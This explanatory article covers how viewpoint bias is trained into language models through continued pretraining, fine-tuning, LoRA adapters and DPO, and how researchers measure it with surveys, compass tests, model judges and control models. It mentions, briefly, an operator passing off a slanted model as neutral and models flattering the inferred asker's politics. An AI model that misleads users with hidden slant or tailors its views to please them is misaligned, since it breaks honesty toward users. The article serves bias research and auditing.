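# Deliberately induced viewpoint bias in fine-tuned language models, and how its sources are measured

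## What is a deliberately induced viewpoint, and how is it trained into a model?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word, which it learns to do from the writing of people with differing views. Researchers have therefore begun to train models further on text from one political, national or demographic group, partly to see whether the models' answers move towards that group's views, and partly to find out where the leanings of ordinary chatbots come from.

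In *OpinionGPT*, Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2023) fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, a model that Meta lets anyone download, on answers that different groups of people had posted on Reddit. They then asked each version for two reputable TV news channels. The German version answered "ZDF and ARD" and the American one "CNN and Fox News". The Latin American version named CNN Brasil and TV Globo, and the Middle Eastern one Al Jazeera and Al Arabiya. None of these answers is wrong, but someone who used only the German version would not see the others.

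### What counts as a viewpoint bias

Viewpoint bias is a systematic tendency to answer contested questions in line with one group's views. It is induced if someone trained it into the model on purpose. One slanted answer is not enough to show bias, since a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. The term does not imply that the view is mistaken. A model has a viewpoint bias whether it consistently favours strict gun laws or consistently opposes them. Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) define political bias similarly in *The Hidden Bias*, as systematic alignment with particular positions. They do not try to describe a neutral model, because one may not exist.

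The term also does not imply that a model holds opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) treat a model's answers as reflecting those who wrote its training text, those who rated its answers and those who designed it. A subjective question has no correct answer to train towards, and they consider even a refusal to be an opinion of a sort.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of bias: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more fully than another, amplifying the slant of the user's question, dismissing the user's view, and declining to discuss politics without good reason. Several of these can occur in an answer that contains only true sentences, so viewpoint bias has to be distinguished from factual error. A reader can catch an invented fact by looking it up,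 but *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) points out that this does not work for bias. The Stanford researcher Andrew Hall made the same distinction in the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), saying that the speed of light is known, while most political questions require people to add their values to the facts. The two problems can still occur together, because partisan articles contain false claims as well as opinions, and a model trained on them may pick up both.

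A model's stereotype of a group is what it associates with that group, which is different from the viewpoint in its ordinary answers. Löhr and colleagues measure stereotyping by telling a model to answer as, say, a woman or a person from Canada, and seeing how far its answers move from its usual ones. A model could lean left in its ordinary answers and still give a caricature of a conservative on request. The distinction matters for tuning because a model tuned to speak for a group may reproduce the stereotype instead of the group's actual views.

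Löhr and colleagues use persona prompting, which means telling a model in its instructions to answer as a member of some group, without training it. Their prompts began "Suppose you are a", followed by the persona. Santurkar and colleagues also tried less direct versions, such as giving the party affiliation as the answer to an earlier survey question. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the role disappears when the prompt is removed. A trained-in viewpoint, by contrast, is stored in the weights and can appear even when nobody has mentioned any group. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as the difference between bias as a fixed property of a model's parameters and bias that a persona can reshape.

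Chatbots that remember earlier conversations add another temporary source of slant. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 Americans asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same questions with memory on and with memory off. With memory on, the answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, without any retraining. Training and prompting can also be combined. OpinionGPT puts the name of a Reddit forum before every question, so its German version has both German training data and a German cue in the prompt.

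### From pretraining to an assistant

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, they train the model on a very large collection of text, adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which has released the data and intermediate versions from every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Two shorter rounds followed, one on 100 billion tokens chosen to improve skills such as mathematics and coding, and one to help the model handle long documents.

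The result is a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, because both follow questions on the internet.

Post-training is everything the developer does to turn the base model into an assistant. The main Olmo 3 models first learn to imitate example answers, then learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempt tasks and receive a reward when they succeed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the same procedure except for the last step, and uses 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 pairs. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining and takes less time. Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for all the base-model training of their larger model and about nine for post-training.

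Someone who wants to induce a viewpoint takes an existing model, either a base model or a finished assistant, and adds a further, smaller round of training. Haller and colleagues used at most about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs for each group. The tools are ordinary. Companies routinely fine-tune models on small, chosen datasets to fit them to a policy or subject area, as Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) note in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*.

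### Three ways to add a viewpoint

Continued pretraining extends the first stage of training with narrower material. The input is plain text, such as several years of articles from one newspaper, rather than questions and answers. If an article contains the phrase "illegal immigrants", the model might have given "undocumented" a probability of 60% and "illegal" only 20%. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the printed word's probability, here about 1.6, and training changes the weights slightly to reduce it. After many thousands of these corrections, the model has absorbed the newspaper's vocabulary, its choice of stories and the assumptions its writers treat as obvious. It writes more like the newspaper, but training hasn't rewarded it for taking a position when asked, so researchers have to test whether it also answers survey questions like the newspaper's readers.

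Fine-tuning on questions and answers is more direct. Each example pairs a question with an answer written by a member of the group or on the group's behalf. This format matches how people will later use the model, and the model learns to produce the answer that the group would be likely to give. The penalty works as before, except that developers usually count only the words of the answer. The model also learns other features the answers share, such as length, tone and spelling. Haller and colleagues, for instance, dropped all posts and replies of more than 75 words because they wanted a model that gives short answers.

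This kind of training can change all of a model's weights (full fine-tuning) or train only an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. The usual adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A table of weights, W, might have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two smaller tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so the model calculates with W + BA. Training changes only the 65,536 numbers in A and B, about 0.4% as many as in W. This reduces the resources needed for training and lets several viewpoints share one model. OpinionGPT, for example, has one copy of Llama 2 and eleven adapters, and users select a viewpoint by selecting its adapter. Removing the adapter restores the untuned model exactly, which makes the tuned and untuned versions easy to compare.

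Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same question, with one marked as preferred. To induce a conservative viewpoint, a researcher would pair a conservative answer with a liberal one and mark the conservative answer as preferred. The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each answer, DPO divides its probability under the model being trained by its probability under the starting model. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, so the first is four times the second. Training rewards a wider gap between the ratios, but the added reward shrinks as the gap grows. A setting controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point.

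The training objective depends only on the gap between the likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The trained model favours one kind of answer over another, and the researcher has to be careful about how the two kinds differ. If the preferred answers are conservative but also longer, the model can satisfy the objective partly by writing at greater length.

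### Why people do it

One reason to train a viewpoint into a model is to study bias openly. While other researchers were trying to suppress slant in language models, Haller and colleagues put slanted versions side by side on a website where users could compare them. Another reason is to represent people whom existing models represent badly. Santurkar and colleagues compared the models of the time with American opinion polls and identified Mormons, widowed people and those aged 65 and over as poorly represented. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly, so training on what such people have written is a natural next step. Santurkar and colleagues caution that a closer match to a group is not always desirable, since some groups hold racist views.

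Some products have a political purpose. The social media site Gab offers a model, Arya, that it describes as "built with Christian values and conservative principles". Elon Musk has promoted his chatbot Grok as an alternative to "woke" AI. In July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version named low birth rates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* considers fine-tuning the most likely cause of Grok's wider move to the right, although a rewrite of the chatbot's instructions could also explain the overnight change. Some partisan products may contain no induced bias. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's network Truth Social, runs on the AI search engine Perplexity, and Brookings saw little sign of tuning beyond a conservative choice of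 sources.

An operator could use the same methods to mislead people by presenting a slanted model as neutral. If the model's facts were right, users would have little evidence of the slant. Haller and colleagues offered access to their model only to researchers because they feared that others would use it to polarise debates or manipulate opinion.

### Two puzzles

Most chat models lean left before any experimenter fine-tunes them, at least on American measures. In June 2026, Schaul put more than two dozen political questions to the models behind the main chatbots. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Google's Gemini was the exception, giving both sides in over 90% of its answers. The test allowed only 30 words per answer,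 which leaves little room for a second side. OpenAI and Google also could not reproduce the one-sided answers. But the general finding predates this test, and *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises the research as showing a left-of-centre tendency in most leading models.

The strength of that tendency depends on the test. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found it on a Swiss political questionnaire but not when models voted on 48 actual Swiss referendums. Arya scored as firmly conservative on the multiple-choice quizzes that Brookings used, but in Schaul's test, which asked for short written answers, it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Models are therefore rarely at the political centre before someone induces a viewpoint, and a tuned model's answers mean little unless they are compared with the untuned model's.

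It is also unclear where the lean comes from. Brookings points to the pretraining text, which includes a large share of Reddit and Wikipedia. Löhr and colleagues suspect the people who rate answers in post-training, who are not representative of humanity as a whole. Outsiders cannot tell because they see only the finished product. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100 for transparency, 17 fewer than the year before, and training data was again one of the weak areas. Being able to download a model does not help much, since Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish their weights and all scored in the bottom half. It is also difficult to compare a base model with the finished assistant. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes attempts to give base models opinion surveys, which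 failed because the answers changed too much with the wording.

*Represented but misread* (2026) uses two open model families, Olmo and Apertus, because their training data is known and their developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Few models are this open, so researchers usually have to add a viewpoint themselves, using data they have chosen, and see what changes. This can show what a given kind of training can do to a model, but it does not by itself establish that the developer's own training did the same.

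## How is the viewpoint in a model's answers measured?

Researchers test whether training has changed a model's viewpoint by putting the same questions to the tuned and untuned versions and comparing the answers. They may record the option a model picks, the text it writes or the probability it gives to each option. The choice matters because a model can lean in opposite directions on different measures, as Gab's Arya did.

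### Survey questions that people have answered

Santurkar and colleagues compared language models' answers with those of Americans using OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. Pew's records also show how 60 groups answered, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over. The researchers gave a model each question with lettered options and looked up the probability of each letter as the next token. They left out the option to refuse, rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared the result with the spread of answers in each group.

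The comparison accounts for the order of the options. Suppose four options run from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks "a great deal". A model that always picks the second option is closer to the group than one that always picks the fourth, although neither ever gives the group's answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the scale to turn one spread of answers into the other. The first model is one step from the group and the second is three. Dividing each distance by three, the largest possible, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an alignment of 0.67 for the first model and 0 for the second. A model's overall alignment with a group is the average of its alignments on all the questions.

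This method compares the full spread of answers, so it can show when a model gives only a group's most popular answer. One OpenAI model of the time put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden, which matches the majority view in some groups but omits the people in them who disagreed. The differences between groups can be small, as with the same model's alignment of 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.72 with liberals. All the questions and groups are American.

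Answers to survey questions also depend on who seems to be asking. For *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six leading models 500 of Pew's most partisan questions. When the asker gave no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77% of the questions. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, though there was less room for an increase. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary test partly measures how a model adapts to whoever it infers is asking, by default an academic who expects left-leaning answers. A tuning experiment that never varies the asker cannot show whether training changed the model's usual answers or its readiness to adapt.

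### The political compass test

The political compass test is an online quiz of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The respondent answers each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores from -10 to +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The test is popular with researchers because it is short and its scores are easy to plot.

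The website does not publish its formula. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 random sets of answers and working out which answers changed which score. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. Switching from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for a social statement. A few changed answers can therefore noticeably shift a model's economic score.

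A score near the centre is especially hard to interpret, because a model that picks options at random, or always picks the first one, will also average close to zero once the researcher has varied the order of the options. Debevc and colleagues warn that the smallest of their eight models may look centrist for this reason.

The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tried ten versions with the same meaning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic axis and -1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" each statement, but -3.2 and -4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website in 2020. On 23 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 agreed under one wording and disagreed under another. It stayed in the left-libertarian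 quarter throughout, so the direction of its lean was much more stable than its exact position.

### Written answers and the bias score

When a model answers in its own words instead of choosing from fixed options, researchers need a way to label the text. Most use a model judge, a language model that labels or scores the leaning of another model's answers. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) tuned models on six topics and had GPT-4 label each answer as left, neutral or right. Their bias score is the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning answers, so it runs from -1, when every answer leans left, to +1, when every answer leans right.

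Suppose an untuned model gives 60% left-leaning, 30% neutral and 10% right-leaning answers. Its bias score is 0.10 - 0.60 = -0.50. After tuning on conservative text, it gives 20% left-leaning, 15% neutral and 65% right-leaning answers, so its score is 0.65 - 0.20 = +0.45. The bias shift is the tuned model's score minus the untuned model's, or 0.45 - (-0.50) = 0.95. The largest shift possible in either direction is 2, but a model that starts at -0.90 can move left by only 0.10, so comparing left-wing and right-wing tuning by the shift alone is unfair.

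Models that answer very differently can also get nearly the same score. Before any tuning, Llama 2 gave 52% left-leaning and 46% right-leaning answers about guns, and almost no neutral ones. Its score of -0.06 is close to that of a model that gives only neutral answers. The prompt may have reduced the number of neutral answers, because Chen and colleagues asked for answers reflecting "a distinct political ideology". Reporting all three shares alongside the score helps distinguish such models.

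Neutral answers are the hardest for judges to label. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with a person's on 180 answers. On a measure where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 scored 0.92 for left-leaning answers, 0.85 for right-leaning ones and 0.42 for neutral ones. Errors like these can change the measured shift between two models. If a judge labelled half of the neutral answers in the example above as left-leaning, the untuned model would score -0.65 and the tuned model about +0.38, giving a shift of 1.03 instead of 0.95.

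GPT-4 had also written the slanted answers in the training data, so it might have been recognising its own phrases. As a check, Chen and colleagues gave the tuned models the compass statements and had a different judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, label the answers. The answers still shifted in the intended directions, although some of Llama 2's shifts after right-wing tuning were very small.

Using several judges helps reveal ambiguous answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, a 2026 study of six AI systems, used two judges to label 27,828 answers, and they agreed on 93.9% of the labels. But their scores for the stance of answers on gun control had a correlation of only 0.40, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell exactly together. On climate change, the judges often disagreed about whether stating the scientific consensus counts as taking a position. The researchers left disputed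 answers out of the stance results, which avoids some errors but also removes many difficult cases.

Judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (2026) describes a test of three judges on answers whose leaning the researchers already knew. On a scale where positive numbers mean left-leaning, the judges gave the left-wing answer an average of 50, the right-wing answer -62 and the balanced answer 16. They agreed closely, but all placed the balanced answer somewhat to the left.

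Researchers therefore need labels from people, ideally for the kinds of answer that are hardest to judge. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the average score from three judges correlated at 0.63 with the average from three people on 100 answers. These answers came from the part of the experiment where the judges had agreed least, so the correlation is probably higher for the whole set. Simpler labels are easier to get right. When Röttger and colleagues asked a judge only whether an answer agreed with a given statement, it matched human labels at least 99% of the time for both models they tested.

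### Probabilities and log-odds

Researchers can also compare the probabilities a model assigns to two options, without using its written answer. They often express the comparison as log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by the other. Log-odds of 0 mean the options are equally likely, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Suppose option A is the conservative answer and B the liberal one, and an untuned model gives A 20% and B 60%. The log-odds for A are ln(0.20/0.60), or about -1.10. If tuning reverses the two probabilities, the log-odds become +1.10, a shift of 2.20, which means the odds on the conservative answer have risen ninefold.

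Log-odds can show changes that a count of chosen options would miss. If the probability of the liberal answer falls from 90% to 60%, the model still usually gives that answer, but the answer's log-odds fall from 2.20 to 0.41. Log-odds can also exaggerate small changes. A rise from 99% to 99.9% increases the log-odds by 2.3, although hardly any user would notice the difference.

Log-odds mean little if the model is unlikely to give either answer. A model that gave A a probability of 0.03% and B 0.01% would have the same log-odds as one that gave them 60% and 20%. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) test which countries models favour, and they check for this problem by adding up the probabilities of the two options. The total was at least 97% for most of their 14 models, but 0.04% for the base version of Mistral 7B.

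The letter with the highest probability may also differ from the answer the model writes, for instance because the model begins with "Sure" or explains why it will not answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two on 414 OpinionQA questions. They differed in up to 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in as few as 13% for the largest. With a sample question answered "C" in its prompt, the largest model gave "C" the highest probability about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. These models are old, but comparing the two is still useful because fine-tuning can change how a model begins its answers as well as what it answers. Probabilities are often more practical for a base model, which may not answer at all.

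### Why a tuned model needs a control

Fine-tuning can move a model's political score even if the training text has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) studied small versions of four open models (Llama 3, Mistral, Falcon 3 and Gemma 3). They used adapters to tune each model separately on eight datasets, one neutral and one political for each of four tasks. They then gave the compass test to the untuned and tuned models, using ten wordings of the instruction and eight combinations of settings that control how a model picks its words, such as the amount of randomness. This produced 2,693 complete tests.

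The settings made little difference, but the wording of the instruction affected the scores of all four models. Fine-tuning also affected every score except Falcon's economic score. Between 27% and 60% of each model's answers changed after fine-tuning, counting changes in strength such as from "agree" to "strongly agree".

| Training text | Kind | Answers that changed | Share of changes to the right |
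|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Neutral | 37% | 35% |
| News articles | Political | 44% | 54% |
| Mathematics questions | Neutral | 48% | 53% |
| Political questions and answers | Political | 46% | 27% |
| General conversations | Neutral | 51% | 72% |
| Political conversations | Political | 42% | 26% |
| Summaries of scientific papers | Neutral | 29% | 38% |
| Summaries of political news | Political | 38% | 45% |

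The neutral datasets changed Llama's answers about as often as the political ones did. Across all four models, with economic and social scores counted separately, tuning on neutral text changed a score significantly in 26 of 32 cases, and tuning on political text did so in 24. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the training data made no difference.

This is true of how often the scores moved, but the two kinds of data often moved them to different positions. In the detailed results from Kamal and colleagues, general conversations shifted Llama's social score by 0.8 points in one direction, and political conversations shifted it by 1.5 points in the other. The political datasets were also not chosen to push one side. The news articles, for example, came from the left, right and centre. The experiment therefore shows that comparing a tuned model only with its untuned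 version is not enough, but it does not show that one-sided training fails to induce a viewpoint.

A control model, tuned the same way on balanced or unrelated data, shows the effect of tuning alone. If a control model in the earlier example moved from -0.50 to -0.20, tuning alone would account for 0.30 of the 0.95 shift, and the conservative content would account for the remaining 0.65. The control data should resemble the partisan data in length, format and number of examples, so that viewpoint is the main difference between them.

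Finding neutral data for a control can be difficult. Chen and colleagues used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and found that tuning on it alone moved Llama 2 to the left, which they suspect is because it contains some political material. Another check is to tune one model on a viewpoint and a second model on its opposite. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a preference for coastal teams to make a model more liberal and a preference for Southern teams to make it more conservative. Both tuned models gave quite different political answers from the original but usually resembled each other, so either result alone could have been mistaken for evidence of the expected effect.

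### Other safeguards

Researchers should test the tuned, untuned and control models with the same set of wordings and report how much the results vary. The wordings must not favour one side. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions using terms associated with opposite sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Switching terms reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. Such terms are a particular problem after tuning on partisan text, because the model may have learned to associate them with one side's answers.

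Reversed statements help separate a viewpoint from a habit of agreeing. A model that agrees both that taxes on the rich are too high and that they are too low has not taken a consistent position. Bladon and Bent apply the same idea by asking which country in a dispute acted more justifiably and then which acted less justifiably. They base their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the preferred answer usually switched when the question was reversed. They also swap the order of the countries and average the results. If a model's true log-odds of choosing one country are 0.4 and being listed first adds 1 to a country's log-odds, the two orders give 1.4 and -0.6, which average to 0.4.

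Asking a model the same question several times shows how much its answers vary by chance, but not how much chance affected its training. To measure that, researchers have to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine choices such as the order of the examples. Kamal and colleagues did this for only one dataset, with three seeds, and compared the quality of the resulting summaries rather than the political scores. Most of their 2,693 tests are repeated measurements of a few dozen trained models, so some differences between datasets could be due to chance in training.

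Refusals should be counted separately from neutral answers. Suppose an untuned model refuses 80 of 100 questions and gives 16 left-leaning and 4 right-leaning answers. After tuning, it answers every question, with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning answers. If the researcher counts refusals as neutral, the bias score falls from -0.12 to -0.60, which looks like a large shift to the left. If the researcher leaves refusals out, the score is -0.60 both before and after tuning. Reporting the refusal rate alongside this score shows that the model answers more often but with the same balance between left and right.

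### Do forced choices predict what a model writes?

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree". Röttger and colleagues argue that tests in this format are a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary use. They found 12 earlier studies that gave models the compass test, ten of which pressed the models to choose an option. Without this pressure, the four OpenAI models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave almost no usable answers. Even the most compliant of their ten models, an early Mistral, did not settle on one option about a quarter of the time. Many of the unusable answers gave arguments for both sides, so forcing a choice had hidden how the models would otherwise have answered.

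Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to write about the same statements, for example in a blog post. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, about a third of the test, the model mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed in writing. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any statement. This suggests that part of the difference came from a tendency to agree in multiple-choice tests. The written answers were also an imperfect standard, because the prompts still told the models to take a clear stance, and on 13 statements GPT-3.5 agreed under one writing prompt and disagreed under another. The researchers recommend testing models in the way that people will use them and limiting any conclusion to that setting.

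Other researchers defend the compass test as a consistent way to compare many models. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* cites research by David Rozado in which models leaned the same way on various questionnaires. This supports the claim that the direction of the lean does not depend on one quiz, but since all the tests were questionnaires, it does not answer the objection about ordinary writing. The wider evidence is mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, summarises some studies in which removing the fixed options strengthened the measured leaning and others in which results were fairly consistent with and without them.

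A later test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), provides better evidence. Its prompts are based on 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, with the subject of each replaced by one of 212 political issues. Each issue appears in a neutral, a positive and a negative form, giving almost 2.5 million prompts. The experiments used a smaller set of 636,000 prompts, with five answers collected for each. A judge placed every answer on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. On a subset of 20 issues, all eight models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. The general lean that questionnaires had found therefore also appears in models' writing, at least on those issues.

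Writing requests cover only one use of a chatbot. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) introduces a test in which a simulated user argues with the model over a longer conversation and presses it for a definite answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that slanted wording moved models in the same direction in both multiple-choice and written answers. A questionnaire can therefore give a first indication of which way tuning has moved a model relative to its control, but researchers have to read the model's written answers to find out what it now tells people about a particular issue.

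## Does training on a group's writing move a model towards the group's views?

Training on a group's writing usually moves a model's answers in the expected direction, though often not far. The best-known evidence comes from three experiments in 2023 and 2024, each using a different method: continued pretraining, fine-tuning on questions and answers, and preference training. None of the trained models had more than 13 billion parameters, and all are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. The experiments' designs still matter because they determine how much of a change in the answers researchers can attribute to the group's views.

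### Continued pretraining on partisan text

In *CommunityLM* (2022), Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on as many by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. After the words "Dr. Fauci is a", the most likely next word was "liar" in the Republican copy and "hero" in the Democratic one.

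Jiang and colleagues then took 30 people and groups from a 2020 survey of Americans and used the tone of each copy's completions to predict which party liked each of them more. With the best prompt wording, the predictions were right 97% of the time. A keyword search that scored the tone of real tweets mentioning each name was right 93% of the time, so training a model gained only about one more correct prediction out of 30. The models had also memorised many tweets, as 65–70% of the generated tweets that the researchers checked were already in the training data. A model that repeats a party's tweets can show whom the party likes, but it may not take the party's side on a question the tweets never addressed.

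In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) tested models on issues instead of politicians. They continued the pretraining of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, another 2019 model, which fills in missing words instead of writing text. They assembled six collections of similar size, one each of left, centre and right text from the news and from Reddit. They sorted the news articles using AllSides, a website that rates the leanings of media outlets. For Reddit, they used other researchers' lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, and took the centre text from non-political forums. They filtered out hateful posts to study the effect of ordinary partisan writing. Each Reddit collection had about 800,000 to 950,000 short posts (roughly 33 to 47 million tokens), and they trained on the text up to 20 times.

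The researchers measured the effect with the political compass test, which they had to adapt for both models. They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ... with this statement", took the ten most likely words for the gap, and compared the total probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". Totals of 60% and 10% would count as "strongly agree", because they differ by more than 30 percentage points, while 40% and 30% would count as "agree". GPT-2 wrote a response to each statement, and another model labelled the response as agreeing or disagreeing. The two models' scores are therefore not comparable. RoBERTa's answers could also be unstable, since a change of a few percentage points can turn "agree" into "disagree" when the totals are close.

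Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left, and right-leaning text moved them to the right. In the most striking case, training RoBERTa on left-leaning Reddit forums moved its social score from 2.97, on the authoritarian side of the compass, to -3.03, on the libertarian side. That is like switching about 13 of the 43 social statements from one extreme answer to the other, going by the scoring formula that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed. Feng and colleagues describe most of the shifts as relatively small, and suspect that they had too little text and training time to override what the models had learned in their original pretraining.

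On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64. For the economic score, the averages were 0.61 points for Reddit and 0.90 for news. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because people on social media argue more about social issues, while the news covers the economy more. The economic figures are too small to support much of an explanation, since one changed answer can shift the economic score by more. The social averages are also hard to interpret, because one shift of 6 points among three Reddit collections would by itself bring the average size of the shifts to 2 points. The researchers must have calculated the 1.60 in some other way, perhaps by letting shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

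Feng and colleagues also split the collections at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump took office, and trained separate models on the earlier and later text. In most cases, the later text left the model further from the centre, which fits the view that American political writing had become more polarised. Among the unexpected results, RoBERTa ended up further to the economic left after training on right-wing Reddit posts from the Trump years than after training on earlier ones. Feng and colleagues speculate that the anti-establishment mood of those forums caused this. The test has only 18 economic statements, so a few unstable answers could also explain it.

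Feng and colleagues tested whether the shifts were small because the models had seen too little partisan text. They trained RoBERTa on larger collections and made more passes through them. The economic score stayed near the centre, and the social score moved somewhat but remained far from the ends of the scale. They were relieved, because they had feared that anyone could make an extremely partisan model this way, but they warned that others might still succeed. The limit does not seem to apply to newer models and other kinds of training, since Graham and colleagues got extreme political answers from models tuned on innocuous-looking text about a single topic.

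### Fine-tuning on answers from group members

Feng and colleagues classified text by where it had appeared, whereas Haller and colleagues, for OpinionGPT, looked for text whose writers had identified themselves as members of a group. They used Reddit forums such as AskAGerman, where anyone may ask a question but only members of the named group are supposed to answer. They found 91 such forums and chose 13 to represent eleven groups: four regions, two political camps, two genders and three age groups. Nobody checks the identity of the people who answer, so the labels depend on users' honesty and on volunteer moderators.

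Haller and colleagues used the title of each post as a question and up to five of the most upvoted direct replies as answers. They removed posts that had no upvotes, contained images or did not include a usable question, and replies that quoted other comments. They also removed comments by anyone who had posted in several related forums, such as both the liberal and the conservative one. They aimed for 20,000 question-answer pairs per group and reached this for eight of the eleven groups. The conservative set had 18,000, the one for old people 15,500 and the German one 11,000. Choosing replies by upvotes means the model is trained on each forum's most popular answers. Anyone on Reddit can vote, so these are not necessarily the answers the group itself prefers.

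Haller and colleagues first fully fine-tuned one small Llama model on all the groups, with a different prompt for each. They then trained a separate adapter for each group on a larger model, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They read answers to a list of questions and found that the answers for different groups overlapped less than before. Because they had changed both the model and the method, it is unclear which reduced the overlap. Mixing in general-purpose training examples had little visible effect, so they trained the final adapters only on the Reddit answers, in three passes.

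The table below gives each version's answers to three political questions. Haller and colleagues shortened the answers to "yes" or "no" but also published the full answers on gun laws.

| Version | Is socialism viable? | Stricter immigration policies? | Stricter gun laws? | Full answer on gun laws, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | No | Yes | No | Gun laws affect only law-abiding people |
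| German | Yes | Yes | Yes | Opposes a total ban and asks why the laws should change |
| Middle Eastern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on a people's culture |
| Latin American | Yes | No | Yes | Wishes there were any gun laws at all |
| Men | Yes | Yes | No | Enforce the existing laws strictly |
| Women | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strongly in favour, citing Australia |
| Liberal | Yes | Yes | Yes | National register, waiting period and a limit on guns per person |
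| Conservative | No | Yes | No | More guns mean less crime |
| Teenagers | No | Yes | No | More thorough background checks and limits on types of gun |
| People over 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A matter for each state |
| Old people | No | Yes | No | Begins with "Yes", then stresses responsibility for one's own safety |

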